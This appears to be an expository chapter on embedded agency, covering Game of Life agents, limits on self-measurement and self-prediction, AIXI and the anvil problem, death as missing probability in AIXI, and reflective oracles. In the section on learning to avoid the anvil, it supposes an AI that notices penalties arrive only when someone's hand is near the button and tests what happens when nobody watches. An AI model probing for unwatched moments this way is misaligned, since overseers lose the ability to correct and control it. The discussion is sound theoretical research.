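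Locality gives every finite region a boundary, made up of the outside cells that can affect it. For a block of 10 by 10 cells and a single tick, the boundary is the surrounding ring of 44 cells. Over two ticks, an influence can travel two cells, so the boundary grows to 96 cells, and over ten ticks it grows to 800.

Lewandowski and colleagues describe an agent using three finite sets of cells. The internal cells hold the agent's memory, the input cells hold its observation, and the output cells hold its action. If the internal cells are in state θ and the input is x, the agent outputs π(x, θ) and its internal state becomes u(x, θ). Each step may take k ticks of the world.

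The one condition in their Proposition 2 is that, for some k, the input cells are exactly the boundary of the internal cells over k ticks. Everything that reaches the agent's internal state then comes through its inputs. They prove that, under this condition, the agent's environment is a POMDP and the agent acts as a policy with memory.

The proof uses the fact that, over k ticks, the internal cells depend only on themselves and their boundary. If that boundary is the input, then θ and x together determine the next internal state, as they do for any policy with memory. The POMDP's hidden state is the colouring of the whole grid, including the agent's internal cells, and its observations and actions are the colours of the input and output cells. A dualistic description can therefore be exactly correct for an embedded agent, even one made of the same cells as its environment.

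### When the world writes to the memory

The condition is hard to meet. Suppose a designer builds an agent in a 10 by 10 block and lists only the cells along its left side as inputs. If a glider, a pattern of five black cells that travels diagonally, arrives from the right and hits the memory, the next internal state depends on cells that are neither internal nor inputs. Two histories with the same memory and the same input can then lead to different memories, so no function u(x, θ) describes what happens. The rover's memory cell had the same problem when radiation changed its contents.

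The designer can restore the condition by treating the whole surrounding ring as input. The collision then counts as an observation, and the debris it leaves is the agent's updated state. Proposition 2 allows this because u is whatever Life does to the internal cells and need not resemble Bayes' rule, so an agent can satisfy the proposition even while its surroundings destroy it.

An agent in Life also cannot have a pure output. Neighbouring cells can each affect the other's next state, so any cell that the memory can change within one tick can also change the memory. Builders of Life patterns can get some protection from eaters, small patterns that destroy an incoming glider and then recover, but an eater only works against the collisions its builder planned for.

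### What a finite region can do

An agent with n internal cells has at most 2ⁿ internal states, and Lewandowski and colleagues show that this limits its behaviour. If its input never changes, an agent with one internal cell cannot repeat a cycle of three different outputs, because it has only two states. Larger agents have the same problem with longer cycles. The world around the agent can easily check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets balances, but no finite agent can, even with changing inputs, because it would have to count without limit.

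Lewandowski and colleagues add two physical limits. An agent cannot be smaller than the simplest pattern that can perform its function, so it cannot read or write arbitrarily fine detail. It may also need many ticks for each of its own steps and miss what happens in between. Both the size and the delay can be large. The OTCA metapixel, a Life pattern that simulates Life itself, uses a block of 2,048 by 2,048 cells to simulate one cell and takes 35,328 ticks to simulate one tick.

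### An agent that observes only its own actions

The "big world hypothesis" in the paper's title is the idea that the world is always too big for an agent to learn a final solution, so the agent should keep adapting. To measure how well it adapts, Lewandowski and colleagues define *interactivity*:

$$I=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's inputs and outputs over some coming period. The second term is the length of the shortest program that does this given the agent's past. An agent scores almost nothing if its inputs and outputs are always zero, because its future is simple, or if they are pure noise, because its past does not help shorten the program. The best achievable score grows with the agent's capacity.

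An agent can score highly without learning in the everyday sense. If it endlessly repeats the same random string of 1,000 bits, it scores about 1,000 after the first pass, because the string has no short description but anyone with a record of the past can copy it. Lewandowski and colleagues count any updating of the internal state as learning, so keeping track of its place in the string qualifies.

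No program can compute K in general, so their experiment uses prediction errors instead. It runs on ordinary neural networks, not in Life, and has no environment. The agent's action is a list of 1,000 numbers, and its only observation is its own previous action. One network, the policy, turns each action into the next. A second, linear network predicts future actions. At every step the program plans ten actions ahead and measures the predictor's total error on them twice, once with the predictor frozen and once with it learning. The score is the first total minus the second. To score well, the policy must choose actions that the predictor cannot yet predict but can quickly learn to.

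The researchers compared a purely linear policy network with one that used ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and so let the network compute more complicated functions. The linear policy maintained its score by producing a wave that slowly changed shape. The ReLU policy's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Adding layers to the linear network raised its score considerably, while widening them helped only slightly.

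The networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that training through a ten-step plan can be unstable, which may explain part of the difference. The score also partly builds in the need to keep learning, because it is zero by definition if the predictor stops changing. The set-up does separate two easily confused kinds of self-observation, since the agent observes everything it does but not the network weights that produce its actions or the weights that determine its score.

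### Thirty-two states and eight memories

Counting states gives a limit on what any observer inside a world can distinguish. Suppose the agent's memory has 3 bits and the rest of its world has 2. The world then has 2⁵ = 32 joint states, but the memory has only 2³ = 8. If all 32 can occur, each memory state occurs with four different states of the other two bits, and the agent cannot tell those four apart. Storing probabilities does not remove this limit, because an agent with eight memory states can hold at most eight different beliefs.

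The argument depends on all 32 states being possible. If the agent copies the two outside bits into two of its memory bits, only eight joint states are possible immediately afterwards, and the memory is different in each.

| Moment | Possible joint states | Joint states for each memory state |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 32 | 4 |
| Just after copying both outside bits | 8 | 1 |
| After one outside bit changes at random | 16 | 2 |
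| After the other does too | 32 | 4 |

The agent has lost whatever the two memory bits held before, and its knowledge is complete only until the outside bits change. With four independent outside bits, its knowledge could not be complete even briefly, because its three bits of memory cannot hold copies of all four.

### Breuer's theorem

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

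*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem in two parts. First, an observer cannot distinguish two states of the whole system if the observer's own state is the same in both. Second, at least one such pair of states exists whenever the observer is only part of the system.

For a classical system, a proof needs two assumptions. The observer's conclusion must depend only on its own present state, and the whole system must have two states that differ only outside the observer. The observer then reaches the same conclusion in both states, and that conclusion either fits both or is wrong about one of them. The argument does not depend on how the system reached its present state, so it holds whether or not chance was involved. The full set of 32 states meets the second assumption, but the eight that remain just after copying do not.

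*Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) uses the term "inference map" for the step from the observer's state back to the state of the whole, and notes that this step can be ambiguous. In quantum physics, some of the missing information lies in correlations between the parts. Breuer derives the corollary that observers cannot measure Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen correlations between themselves and an outside system.

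The theorem applies only to *present* states. An agent could still work out this evening exactly what state it was in at noon, if enough evidence survives. The theorem also does not imply that the agent's ignorance must be about itself. In the counting example, the four indistinguishable states differ only outside the memory. To derive a limit on self-knowledge, we have to treat both the memory and what lies outside it as parts of the agent. Suppose the five bits are a robot's entire computer, with three bits for its self-model and two for everything else. If all 32 states are possible, the self-model cannot distinguish them all.

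### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, reviews limits that do not depend on counting states. He starts from the idea that whether an agent is observing, predicting, remembering or controlling, it considers a question and gives a yes-or-no answer that is either right or wrong.

Let u be a complete history of the universe. X(u) is the question the agent considers, together with the way it sets up its instruments. Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Γ(u) is the quantity the question is about, such as the temperature at noon. Wolpert calls the pair (X, Y) an *inference device*. The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a question x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

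$$Y(u)=1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\Gamma(u)=\gamma$$

The definition requires the device to be right in every history in which it considers the question. Wolpert also assumes that Γ can take at least two values. He makes no assumptions about the laws of physics, so the limits would apply even to devices that could compute things no Turing machine can or send signals faster than light. The devices don't need to be able to refer to themselves.

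Suppose a lamp is connected to a device so that the lamp is on when the device answers no and off when it answers yes. If the question is "Is the lamp on?", either answer is wrong. Every device therefore has at least one quantity that it cannot infer, which is the opposite of its own answer. Wolpert describes the proofs as extensions of Epimenides' paradox, in which a Cretan says that all Cretans are liars. The petrol forecaster had the same problem when the station's owner reacted against every forecast.

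This limit is narrow, because the agent could print "no" and still store a correct prediction about the lamp in a memory cell that isn't connected to the lamp. In Wolpert's terms, that cell defines a second device with its own answer. If another lamp were connected to the cell, the second device would be wrong about that lamp.

Two computers that check each other cannot both be infallible either. Suppose each can infer the other's answer, and any pair of questions can be put to them together. If the first is asked whether the second's answer is yes, and the second is asked whether the first's answer is no, then the first is right only if their answers match and the second only if they differ, so at least one is wrong. Wolpert also considers devices that are only probably right, and finds a limit on the product of two devices' error probabilities that resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

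Despite these limits, two computers can catch most of each other's faults, because ordinary faults are not wired to contradict the computer that looks for them. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, are more pessimistic about self-monitoring. They use a general model of physical interaction to derive severe restrictions on what self-observation and self-control can mean, including for systems that add such abilities to a "meta-level" component.

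### Whether an agent fits inside its own head

Demski and Garrabrant write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head", because a fully detailed model of a world that contains the agent would need a self-model as big as the agent. One reader objected that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves. Another replied that this requires infinitely many points, whereas a real computer has finite memory.

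Even with finite memory, a program can contain a complete description of itself. In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved his recursion theorem, which implies that for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as input, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. An English sentence can show the trick:

> Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

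Anyone who applies the instruction to the quoted words will write out the entire line. The quotation contains only half the line, but the reader uses it twice, first as plain text and then as a quotation, so the line does not need to contain an infinite series of smaller copies of itself. Demski and Garrabrant use this technique, called quining, to let an agent's program and its world's program refer to each other.

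John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1940s to design a self-reproducing machine in a cellular automaton. The machine reads an instruction tape to build a new body, then copies the tape into that body without interpreting it. Because the machine copies the tape directly, the tape only has to describe the body. Hobbyists have since built self-copying patterns in Life.

A self-description can also be much smaller than the agent. If a one-megabyte program runs on a computer with a gigabyte of blank memory, the program's text and the words "followed by zeros" describe almost the whole machine. A finite agent can therefore have an exact description of its own program, and the slogan is wrong if it means otherwise.

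The claim that an agent cannot contain a complete description of itself is closer to the truth for its full current state than for its program. The program's text stays the same while it runs, so one copy remains accurate, but the state may change at every tick, and recording it changes it again. Compression can help with some states, and a nearly blank memory could even contain an exact description of itself, including the description. But n bits have 2ⁿ states, and there are only 2ⁿ − 1 strings of fewer than n bits, so no method can give every state a shorter description. If camera images fill a one-gigabyte memory, an exact description of that memory will usually need about another gigabyte. In practice, an agent can keep track of a summary, such as its free memory or processor temperature.

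Predicting its own action before it acts is a separate problem for the agent. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 steps to decide, and begins by simulating the whole decision step by step. The simulation alone would take at least 1,000 steps, leaving none for the rest of the decision. It would also have to include a simulation of itself, another simulation within that, and so on. Having the source code does not help, because the agent lacks time rather than information.

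Predicting an agent may not require simulating it. If a thermostat always heats after a report of "cold", anyone can predict that it will do so without tracing the electricity through its circuits. But no shortcut works for all agents. For any program that tries to predict whether an agent will choose left or right, we can build an agent that runs the program on its own source code, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows, and then does the opposite of what the program predicts. The program therefore either gets this agent wrong or fails to answer before it acts. An outside observer with a faster computer could still predict the agent correctly, provided the agent doesn't receive the prediction. Reflective oracles, which may answer some questions at random, are one theoretical way around the problem.

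### The infinite-regress argument

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) offers a broader limit. Brcic and Yampolskiy count an agent as aware of something if the agent observes it and has a predictive model of it. They assume that the agent has limited computing resources, that every process uses at least some minimum amount of them, that information takes time to travel, and that awareness of a process can lag behind the process by only a limited time.

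The first argument is that no process can be aware of itself. If one were, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would have to be aware of that awareness too, and so on without end. This would require infinite results from finite resources.

One result can cover several levels of awareness, so the argument is wrong to assume that each level needs a new one. Suppose a program measures how long each of its cycles takes and predicts that the next will take 7 milliseconds, including the 1 millisecond it spends on measuring and predicting. It needs only one number to observe and predict the running time of the whole process, including the prediction itself. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves say that a model should be simpler than the process it models. Such a model leaves things out, so it need not contain a separate model of every level. The regress would start only if a model had to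 reproduce every detail of itself separately.

They then claim that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. To prove this, they draw an arrow from each aware process to the process it is aware of. If a process has no arrow pointing to it, the agent is unaware of it and the claim is true. Otherwise, they take a connected group of processes, treat it as one large process and conclude from the first argument that the agent cannot be aware of the whole group.

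The second case requires a loop, because if every process in a finite diagram has an arrow pointing to it, following the arrows backwards eventually leads to a process already visited. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether such loops can exist. If loops are impossible, some process must have no arrow pointing to it, and the claim follows without the regress. Otherwise, the claim rests entirely on the faulty first argument.

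The paper's table of results describes the proof as a sketch, but part of the conclusion holds. Breuer's theorem already rules out perfect self-awareness, in the sense of a model that distinguishes every present state of the agent containing it. It does not follow, however, that some process must go completely unmodelled. For example, two computers in a rover could each predict the other's workload from a reading one second old. Part of each workload would be the work of predicting the other, and a single number for the total workload would include it.

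## AIXI: an ideal agent outside its world

An agent made of cells in the Game of Life has limited memory and time. AIXI, the dualistic agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has unlimited amounts of both, so we can use it to ask which problems of self-modelling would remain without those limits. AIXI is still a reference point in research on advanced AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes Universal AI, the theory to which AIXI belongs, as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence.

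### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step t, AIXI takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give its action rule in two parts, which combine into

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

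At the right-hand end of the formula, each p is a program that could be AIXI's environment, and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The program reads AIXI's actions one at a time and prints a percept after each. The last sum includes only the programs that would print the percepts e₁ to e_m in response to the actions a₁ to a_m. The percepts before step t have already arrived, so the sum excludes any program that would have printed something else, and this is the only learning rule AIXI needs.

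Each remaining program p has weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations of its experience. The weighted programs form AIXI's *mixture*.

The bracket contains the total reward from step t to step m, the last step AIXI plans for. The operations in front of the bracket alternate between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts. AIXI cannot choose its percepts, but it can choose each later action after seeing the percepts before it.

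Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4:1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In the first program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right button gives 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. AIXI has two presses left. If it starts with the left button, its expected reward from that press is 0.8. The reward then reveals which program is correct, so AIXI is certain to get 1 from the second press, for an expected total of 1.8. Starting with the right button gives an expected total of 1.2. An agent that had to fix both presses in advance could expect at most 1.6.

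No computer can follow the rule exactly. There are infinitely many programs, and no algorithm can identify in advance all those that run forever without printing their next percept.

### What the mixture includes

The programs are deterministic, but as MIRI explains, a program's first bits can make the machine use the rest as coin flips. The mixture can therefore include any POMDP whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Suppose a simulator of the rover with the unreliable camera takes 300 bits. Many programs begin with these 300 bits and continue with different coin flips, which determine the motor's condition and the camera's reports. The weights of the programs that print a given series of percepts add up to 2⁻³⁰⁰ times the probability of that series under the POMDP.

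The mixture therefore includes the four-square robot's world with a working motor, the same world with a motor that may be dead, and versions with any other set of hidden faults that a program can describe, whether or not a designer has thought of them.

No program in the mixture contains AIXI. Each one receives AIXI's actions as input, so it does not have to compute them. It could not do so exactly, because AIXI's choices depend on the whole mixture and are harder to compute than any environment in it.

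Making AIXI computable does not solve this. The variant AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per percept. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, puts AIXItl's size at roughly t × 2ˡ, or about 10³⁰ × t when l is 100. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, concludes that a predictor with such limits assigns zero probability to its own existence, because any world that runs it must take more than t steps per turn.

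The claim that AIXI is the best possible agent also has gaps. According to MIRI, the existing proofs about its actions assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. One shows that AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn from its own mixture, which is little more than a restatement of its definition. The mixture's weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

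### The anvil problem

Suppose that AIXI runs on a computer in a laboratory, controls a robot arm, and considers dropping an anvil on the computer. This would end the calculation, but the formula treats it as an ordinary action a_t, followed by the best a_{t+1}, the best a_{t+2} and so on. Every program in the mixture takes these later actions as input from outside, so AIXI has no direct way to represent the destruction of the computer that chooses them.

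Bensinger presents the argument as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, and draws on the views of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for his own side. Xia suggests connecting AIXI to a scanner that reads AIXI's memory, so that it could learn how blows to its casing affect the readings. Bensinger replies that AIXI would still predict that all its future actions will follow from correct updates on its present memories, because this assumption is built into its formula, whatever the scanner shows.

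This leaves out events like the damage to the rover's memory cell. AIXI could anticipate such an event only indirectly, by modelling a world that replaces its well-chosen actions with worse ones. Bensinger likewise points out that AIXItl cannot understand that improving its own hardware would alter its later choices.

### Naturalized induction

Soares and Bensinger trace the problem to *Solomonoff induction*, the method AIXI uses to predict its percepts. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed weighting programs by their length to predict a sequence. *Naturalized induction* is the problem of learning a model of the world that includes the learner. MIRI compares AIXI's environment to a world with a slot that the agent fits into.

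Soares asks what it would take to state the naturalized problem as precisely as Solomonoff stated his.

| Question | Solomonoff's answer | Difficulty for an embedded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which worlds are possible? | Every program that prints a sequence of bits | Most programs do not contain the agent, and nobody has a precise definition of "contain" |
| How do we score the agent? | By the logarithm of the probability it gave to each bit | The world can alter the agent's internals, and the agent can build new sensors |
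| How do we weight the worlds? | By 2 to the power of minus the program's length | It is unclear how to measure the simplicity of a possible reality |

Soares's example is the *Heating Up* game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires a very long calculation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. He argues that none of AIXI's environments can capture this game, because they receive only the agent's action, while the heat comes from the calculation that produces the action.

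A reader commenting on the post that announced Soares's report suggested giving the computer heat sensors, so that its observations would include information about its place in the world. If the agent played many times, it could learn that the box is usually empty after a hot reading. But AIXI's formula has no term for the length of its own calculation, so it cannot decide to calculate less, however good its sensors are.

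Bensinger instead proposes splitting each hypothesis into a description of a physical world and a *bridge hypothesis*, which identifies the events in that world that are the agent's experiences. AIXI's bridge is fixed, since its experiences are always whatever the program prints. An agent with bridge hypotheses could conclude that its thoughts take place in the computer under the anvil.

Xia objects that nobody has shown mathematically that this would work better, and Bensinger accepts that the worry is reasonable. MIRI describes a similar structure and also doubts that it is the right one, remarking that babies do not seem to learn this way. Another obstacle, according to Soares, is that an embedded agent must reason about a world too large for it to compute, and he wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed.

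### Learning to avoid the anvil

AIXI may not need to understand its own destruction to avoid it. Xia proposes that engineers reduce its reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil or goes near a cliff. AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, so after eight such dangers it should expect low rewards from a ninth.

Bensinger answers that this training would teach AIXI what its engineers consider dangerous, so it would have no reason to expect a penalty for a danger they had overlooked. It might also suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff and accept a small penalty to find out. It could also notice that penalties come only when somebody's hand is near the button, then test what happens when nobody is there.

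A reader of Bensinger's post asked why two identical machines, each with a camera and some practice in front of a mirror, could not learn to recognise each other. Another reader replied that this would not teach them about death, because one machine's percepts continue after the other is destroyed, and the destruction is only one more input. The first reader then proposed a stronger version, in which several AIXItls can also read one another's percepts. One of them might find that the simplest explanation of all these percepts treats every machine alike, including itself. If an anvil then fell on another machine and turned its percepts to garbage, the survivor would expect an anvil to do the same to its own. The survivor's percepts would still be continuing, but it could generalise from what it had read, as it does from other inputs. It would learn to expect garbage and low rewards, which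 may be enough to make it avoid anvils.

Xia also proposes adding programs that stop, or that print a special "death" symbol forever. Bensinger argues that AIXI would never strongly expect such an ending, because for any program that reproduces AIXI's past percepts and then predicts death, a shorter one reproduces the same percepts and carries on.

This argument about length is weaker than it looks. Suppose the shortest program that fits AIXI's experience simulates the whole laboratory and reads each percept from the simulated camera's cable. When a simulated anvil cuts the cable, this program prints blank percepts without needing extra bits, while a program that kept printing pictures of the laboratory would need them. AIXI might therefore expect blank percepts and no reward after the cut, although it would still plan actions for that period.

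### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AIXI's mixture already allows for an end to its percepts. Because some programs never print another percept, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. The amount missing, for an environment ν after a history h and an action a, is

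$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

If an environment gives its two possible percepts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the probability that neither arrives is 0.1. AIXI needs a percept to produce its next action, so the interaction ends if none arrives. Martin and colleagues call this the agent's death. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as it would if death were a permanent state in which every reward was zero.

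This makes the agent's attitude to death depend on its reward scale. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.5 at each of the next ten steps. Staying alive is worth 5, and dying is worth 0. If an engineer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −5, but dying is still worth 0. Subtracting the same amount from every reward ordinarily does not change which policy is best, but here it does, because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from.

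Martin and colleagues study AIμ, an agent like AIXI that knows its true environment from the start. They prove that if rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above zero, AIμ will not take an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever it can. They suggest that designers might use negative rewards to make an agent destroy itself before it becomes dangerously capable, though they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a risk.

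AIXI has to use its experience to estimate its chance of dying, and that experience is biased. Suppose it considers only two possible worlds and initially assigns them equal probability. The worlds are identical except that AIXI cannot die in the safe one and has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step in the risky one. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.9.

| Steps survived | Probability of the risky world | Estimated chance of dying at the next step |
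|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.259 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.108 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.05% |

If the risky world is the real one, the true chance is still 10 per cent. AIXI cannot correct its estimate from experience, because the only evidence for the risky world would be its own death.

Martin and colleagues prove a general version. They compare a risky environment with its safe counterpart, which rescales the probabilities of the percepts so that they add up to one. The ratio of AIXI's belief in the risky environment to its belief in the safe one never rises, and it falls each time AIXI survives a risk. If the environment is computable and AIXI goes on surviving, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero.

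The result applies only to the actions AIXI takes. In another of their examples, AIXI chooses between an action that is always safe and a jump off a cliff that is certain to be fatal. AIXI never jumps, so its percepts are the same as they would be if jumping were harmless. It can therefore go on believing that a jump might kill it. Like the rover with its steep slopes, it cannot learn this by trying.

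Missing probability thus gives AIXI a way to represent the end of its percepts. To treat the anvil as a danger, AIXI must also give enough weight to programs that stop producing percepts when the anvil lands. Missing probability does not cover a blow that leaves the computer running with altered memories, because percepts continue to arrive.

### Actions and percepts in one sequence

Wyeth and Hutter examine *Joint AIXI*, which they call the most direct way to turn AIXI into an embedded agent. It models its actions and percepts as a single sequence, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, which one program might generate in full. It uses this joint model to predict each percept, then plans as AIXI does.

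AIXI raises the weight of programs that predicted its percepts, while Joint AIXI raises the weight of programs that predicted its actions as well. This could help a rover whose processor skips steps when its motor is weak. Suppose the rover chooses to drive 90 per cent of the time with a healthy motor but only 50 per cent of the time with a weak one, and otherwise waits. If the prior probability of a weak motor is 0.1, a choice to wait raises it to 0.357. An agent that treats its actions as outside input would learn nothing from this choice.

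Joint AIXI uses the same reasoning when it compares actions it has not yet taken. Driving would lower the probability of a weak motor to 0.058, so joint AIXI may favour driving partly because doing so would be evidence that the motor is not weak. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an action by the outcomes that are likely given that the agent takes it.

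Their simplest environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and no observations. The reward equals the action. If the agent chooses 1, 0, 0, 1, the joint sequence is 11000011, in which every second symbol repeats the one before.

AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. The program that copies each action is never wrong, and if it is 20 bits long, it has a weight of 2⁻²⁰. AIXI's mixture therefore gives the whole series of correct percepts a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, however long the series becomes. This is only possible if the probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1.

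Joint AIXI can fail to learn the rule. No program in its mixture produces its actions, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They prove that, for some series of actions, the probability of the correct percept infinitely often falls below a fixed level less than 1. The probability of the whole series of correct percepts therefore shrinks to zero.

Two invented programs show how the actions can do this. The first gives each action a probability of one half and then copies it. The second predicts that the next action will be 1 and then prints nothing more. Suppose their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the adversary picks 1. The copier gave this action a probability of one half and the second program gave it 1, so their weights become 0.45 and 0.1. The copier's share of the total weight falls to 0.82, and the remaining 0.18 is missing probability.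 The next percept will rule out the second program, but the mixture contains infinitely many others that stop later. The adversary has to keep picking actions that such programs predicted.

The remedy is to *normalise* the predictions by dividing the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their sum, so that they add up to one. In the example, this raises the copier's 0.82 to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised joint model eventually predicts the percepts of any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even if an adversary picks the actions, as long as percepts keep arriving. So in the copying environment, the lost probability does not go to the wrong percept, because normalising would not remove that error. On Martin and colleagues' interpretation, joint AIXI wrongly expects its own death.

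A drawback of normalising is that it removes the missing probability that allowed AIXI to represent death. The proof also does not cover random environments, such as that of the rover with its unreliable camera. Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably does not extend to them, but they do not settle the question.

They also describe a third mixture, which includes the same joint programs but adjusts their weights only according to how well they predicted the percepts. An adversary can therefore no longer use the actions to shift the weights. For every series of actions, this mixture gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, so it learns the copying rule without being normalised.

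Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would fail when it chooses its own actions. An agent that had learned the copying rule would choose 1 every time. The failure could not then occur, because it requires a series of actions that no program can compute. But Wyeth and Hutter have not proved that joint AIXI would settle on this behaviour, or that it behaves well in reasonable environments generally. Reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI do not need to imagine an adversary, because their hypotheses include the agent's own policy.

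## Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI is harder to compute than any program in its mixture, so when it plays against another AIXI, none of its hypotheses correctly describes the opponent. This is called the grain of truth problem.

If an agent's hypotheses leave out another agent's strategy, adding it does not easily solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty for two players. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a list of strategies the other might use, and each works out the best strategy against that list. If Ann's best strategy is missing from Ben's list, Ben can add it. But the longer list may change Ben's own best strategy to one missing from Ann's list, and adding that one may change Ann's best strategy too. Each player needs a list that already contains the other's best strategy, given the other's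 list.

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed this problem in 1993 and gave a small working example. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose they play many rounds, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some round and then defect for ever, or defect for ever as soon as their opponent does. A player who is almost sure that the other will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, which is another strategy of the same kind. This list of strategies is therefore complete, but it covers only one known game and very simple opponents. Larger lists proved hard to find, and several theorems suggested that they might not exist.

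### An oracle that may answer at random

A program that can consult a prediction of its own behaviour can do the opposite. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the resulting contradiction with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer in general. A program M can ask it whether some program, possibly M itself, returns 1 with a probability greater than p. For programs that always return 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

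- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

The oracle is *reflective* because the programs it answers questions about can consult the same oracle. A more familiar imaginary device, the halting oracle, determines whether an ordinary program will ever stop. It is not enough here because it cannot in general predict programs that consult a halting oracle.

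Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself returns 1 with a probability greater than one half. It returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong, because the program would never return 1. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always return 1. But if the oracle answers yes with probability one half, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and the third rule allows the random answer.

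No other probability of answering yes would work for this program. If the program asked about 0.3 instead of one half, the oracle would have to answer yes 70 per cent of the time, so that the program returned 1 with probability 0.3.

The petrol forecaster had no correct forecast because the owner's response jumped at one half. Here, randomising the oracle's answer removes the jump. As the oracle's chance of answering yes rises from 0 to 1, the program's chance of returning 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0, so at some point it must equal the threshold. The oracle has to satisfy this condition for infinitely many programs at once, many of which query the oracle about one another, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists.

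A program can use the oracle to estimate a probability by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Ten questions narrow the range to about 0.001. The program can never confirm the exact value, because the oracle may answer randomly when the threshold equals the probability, and without this limit the contradiction would return.

### Opponents as part of the world

An agent can also use the oracle to choose. In an example from Fallenstein and colleagues, action 0 earns the agent $20 and action 1 earns it $15. Suppose it values these outcomes at 1 and 0.75. It writes a small program that works out what each action would lead to and returns 1 with probability

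$$\frac{u(\text{action 1})-u(\text{action 0})+1}{2}=\frac{0.75-1+1}{2}=0.375$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 otherwise. Here the probability is 0.375, so the agent takes action 0 and gets the $20. The method works for any two actions because the probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better.

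The world in this calculation may contain other agents that choose in the same way. Each agent asks the oracle one question instead of simulating the others, which would never end if every agent did it. An agent's opponents are part of its environment, like any other object, and need no special status as "players".

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. If both could predict each other with certainty, whichever was about to lose would switch. With a reflective oracle, both choose heads with probability one half, because any other probability would give one of them a reason to change. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that their agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for each equilibrium, there is a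 reflective oracle that leads them to play it. In games with several equilibria, which one they play depends on the oracle.

### How close a computer can get

The original existence proof gave no method of computing a reflective oracle. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proved that at least one such oracle is *limit-computable*. This means a program can print successive estimates that approach each correct value, but nobody can tell in general how close the latest estimate is.

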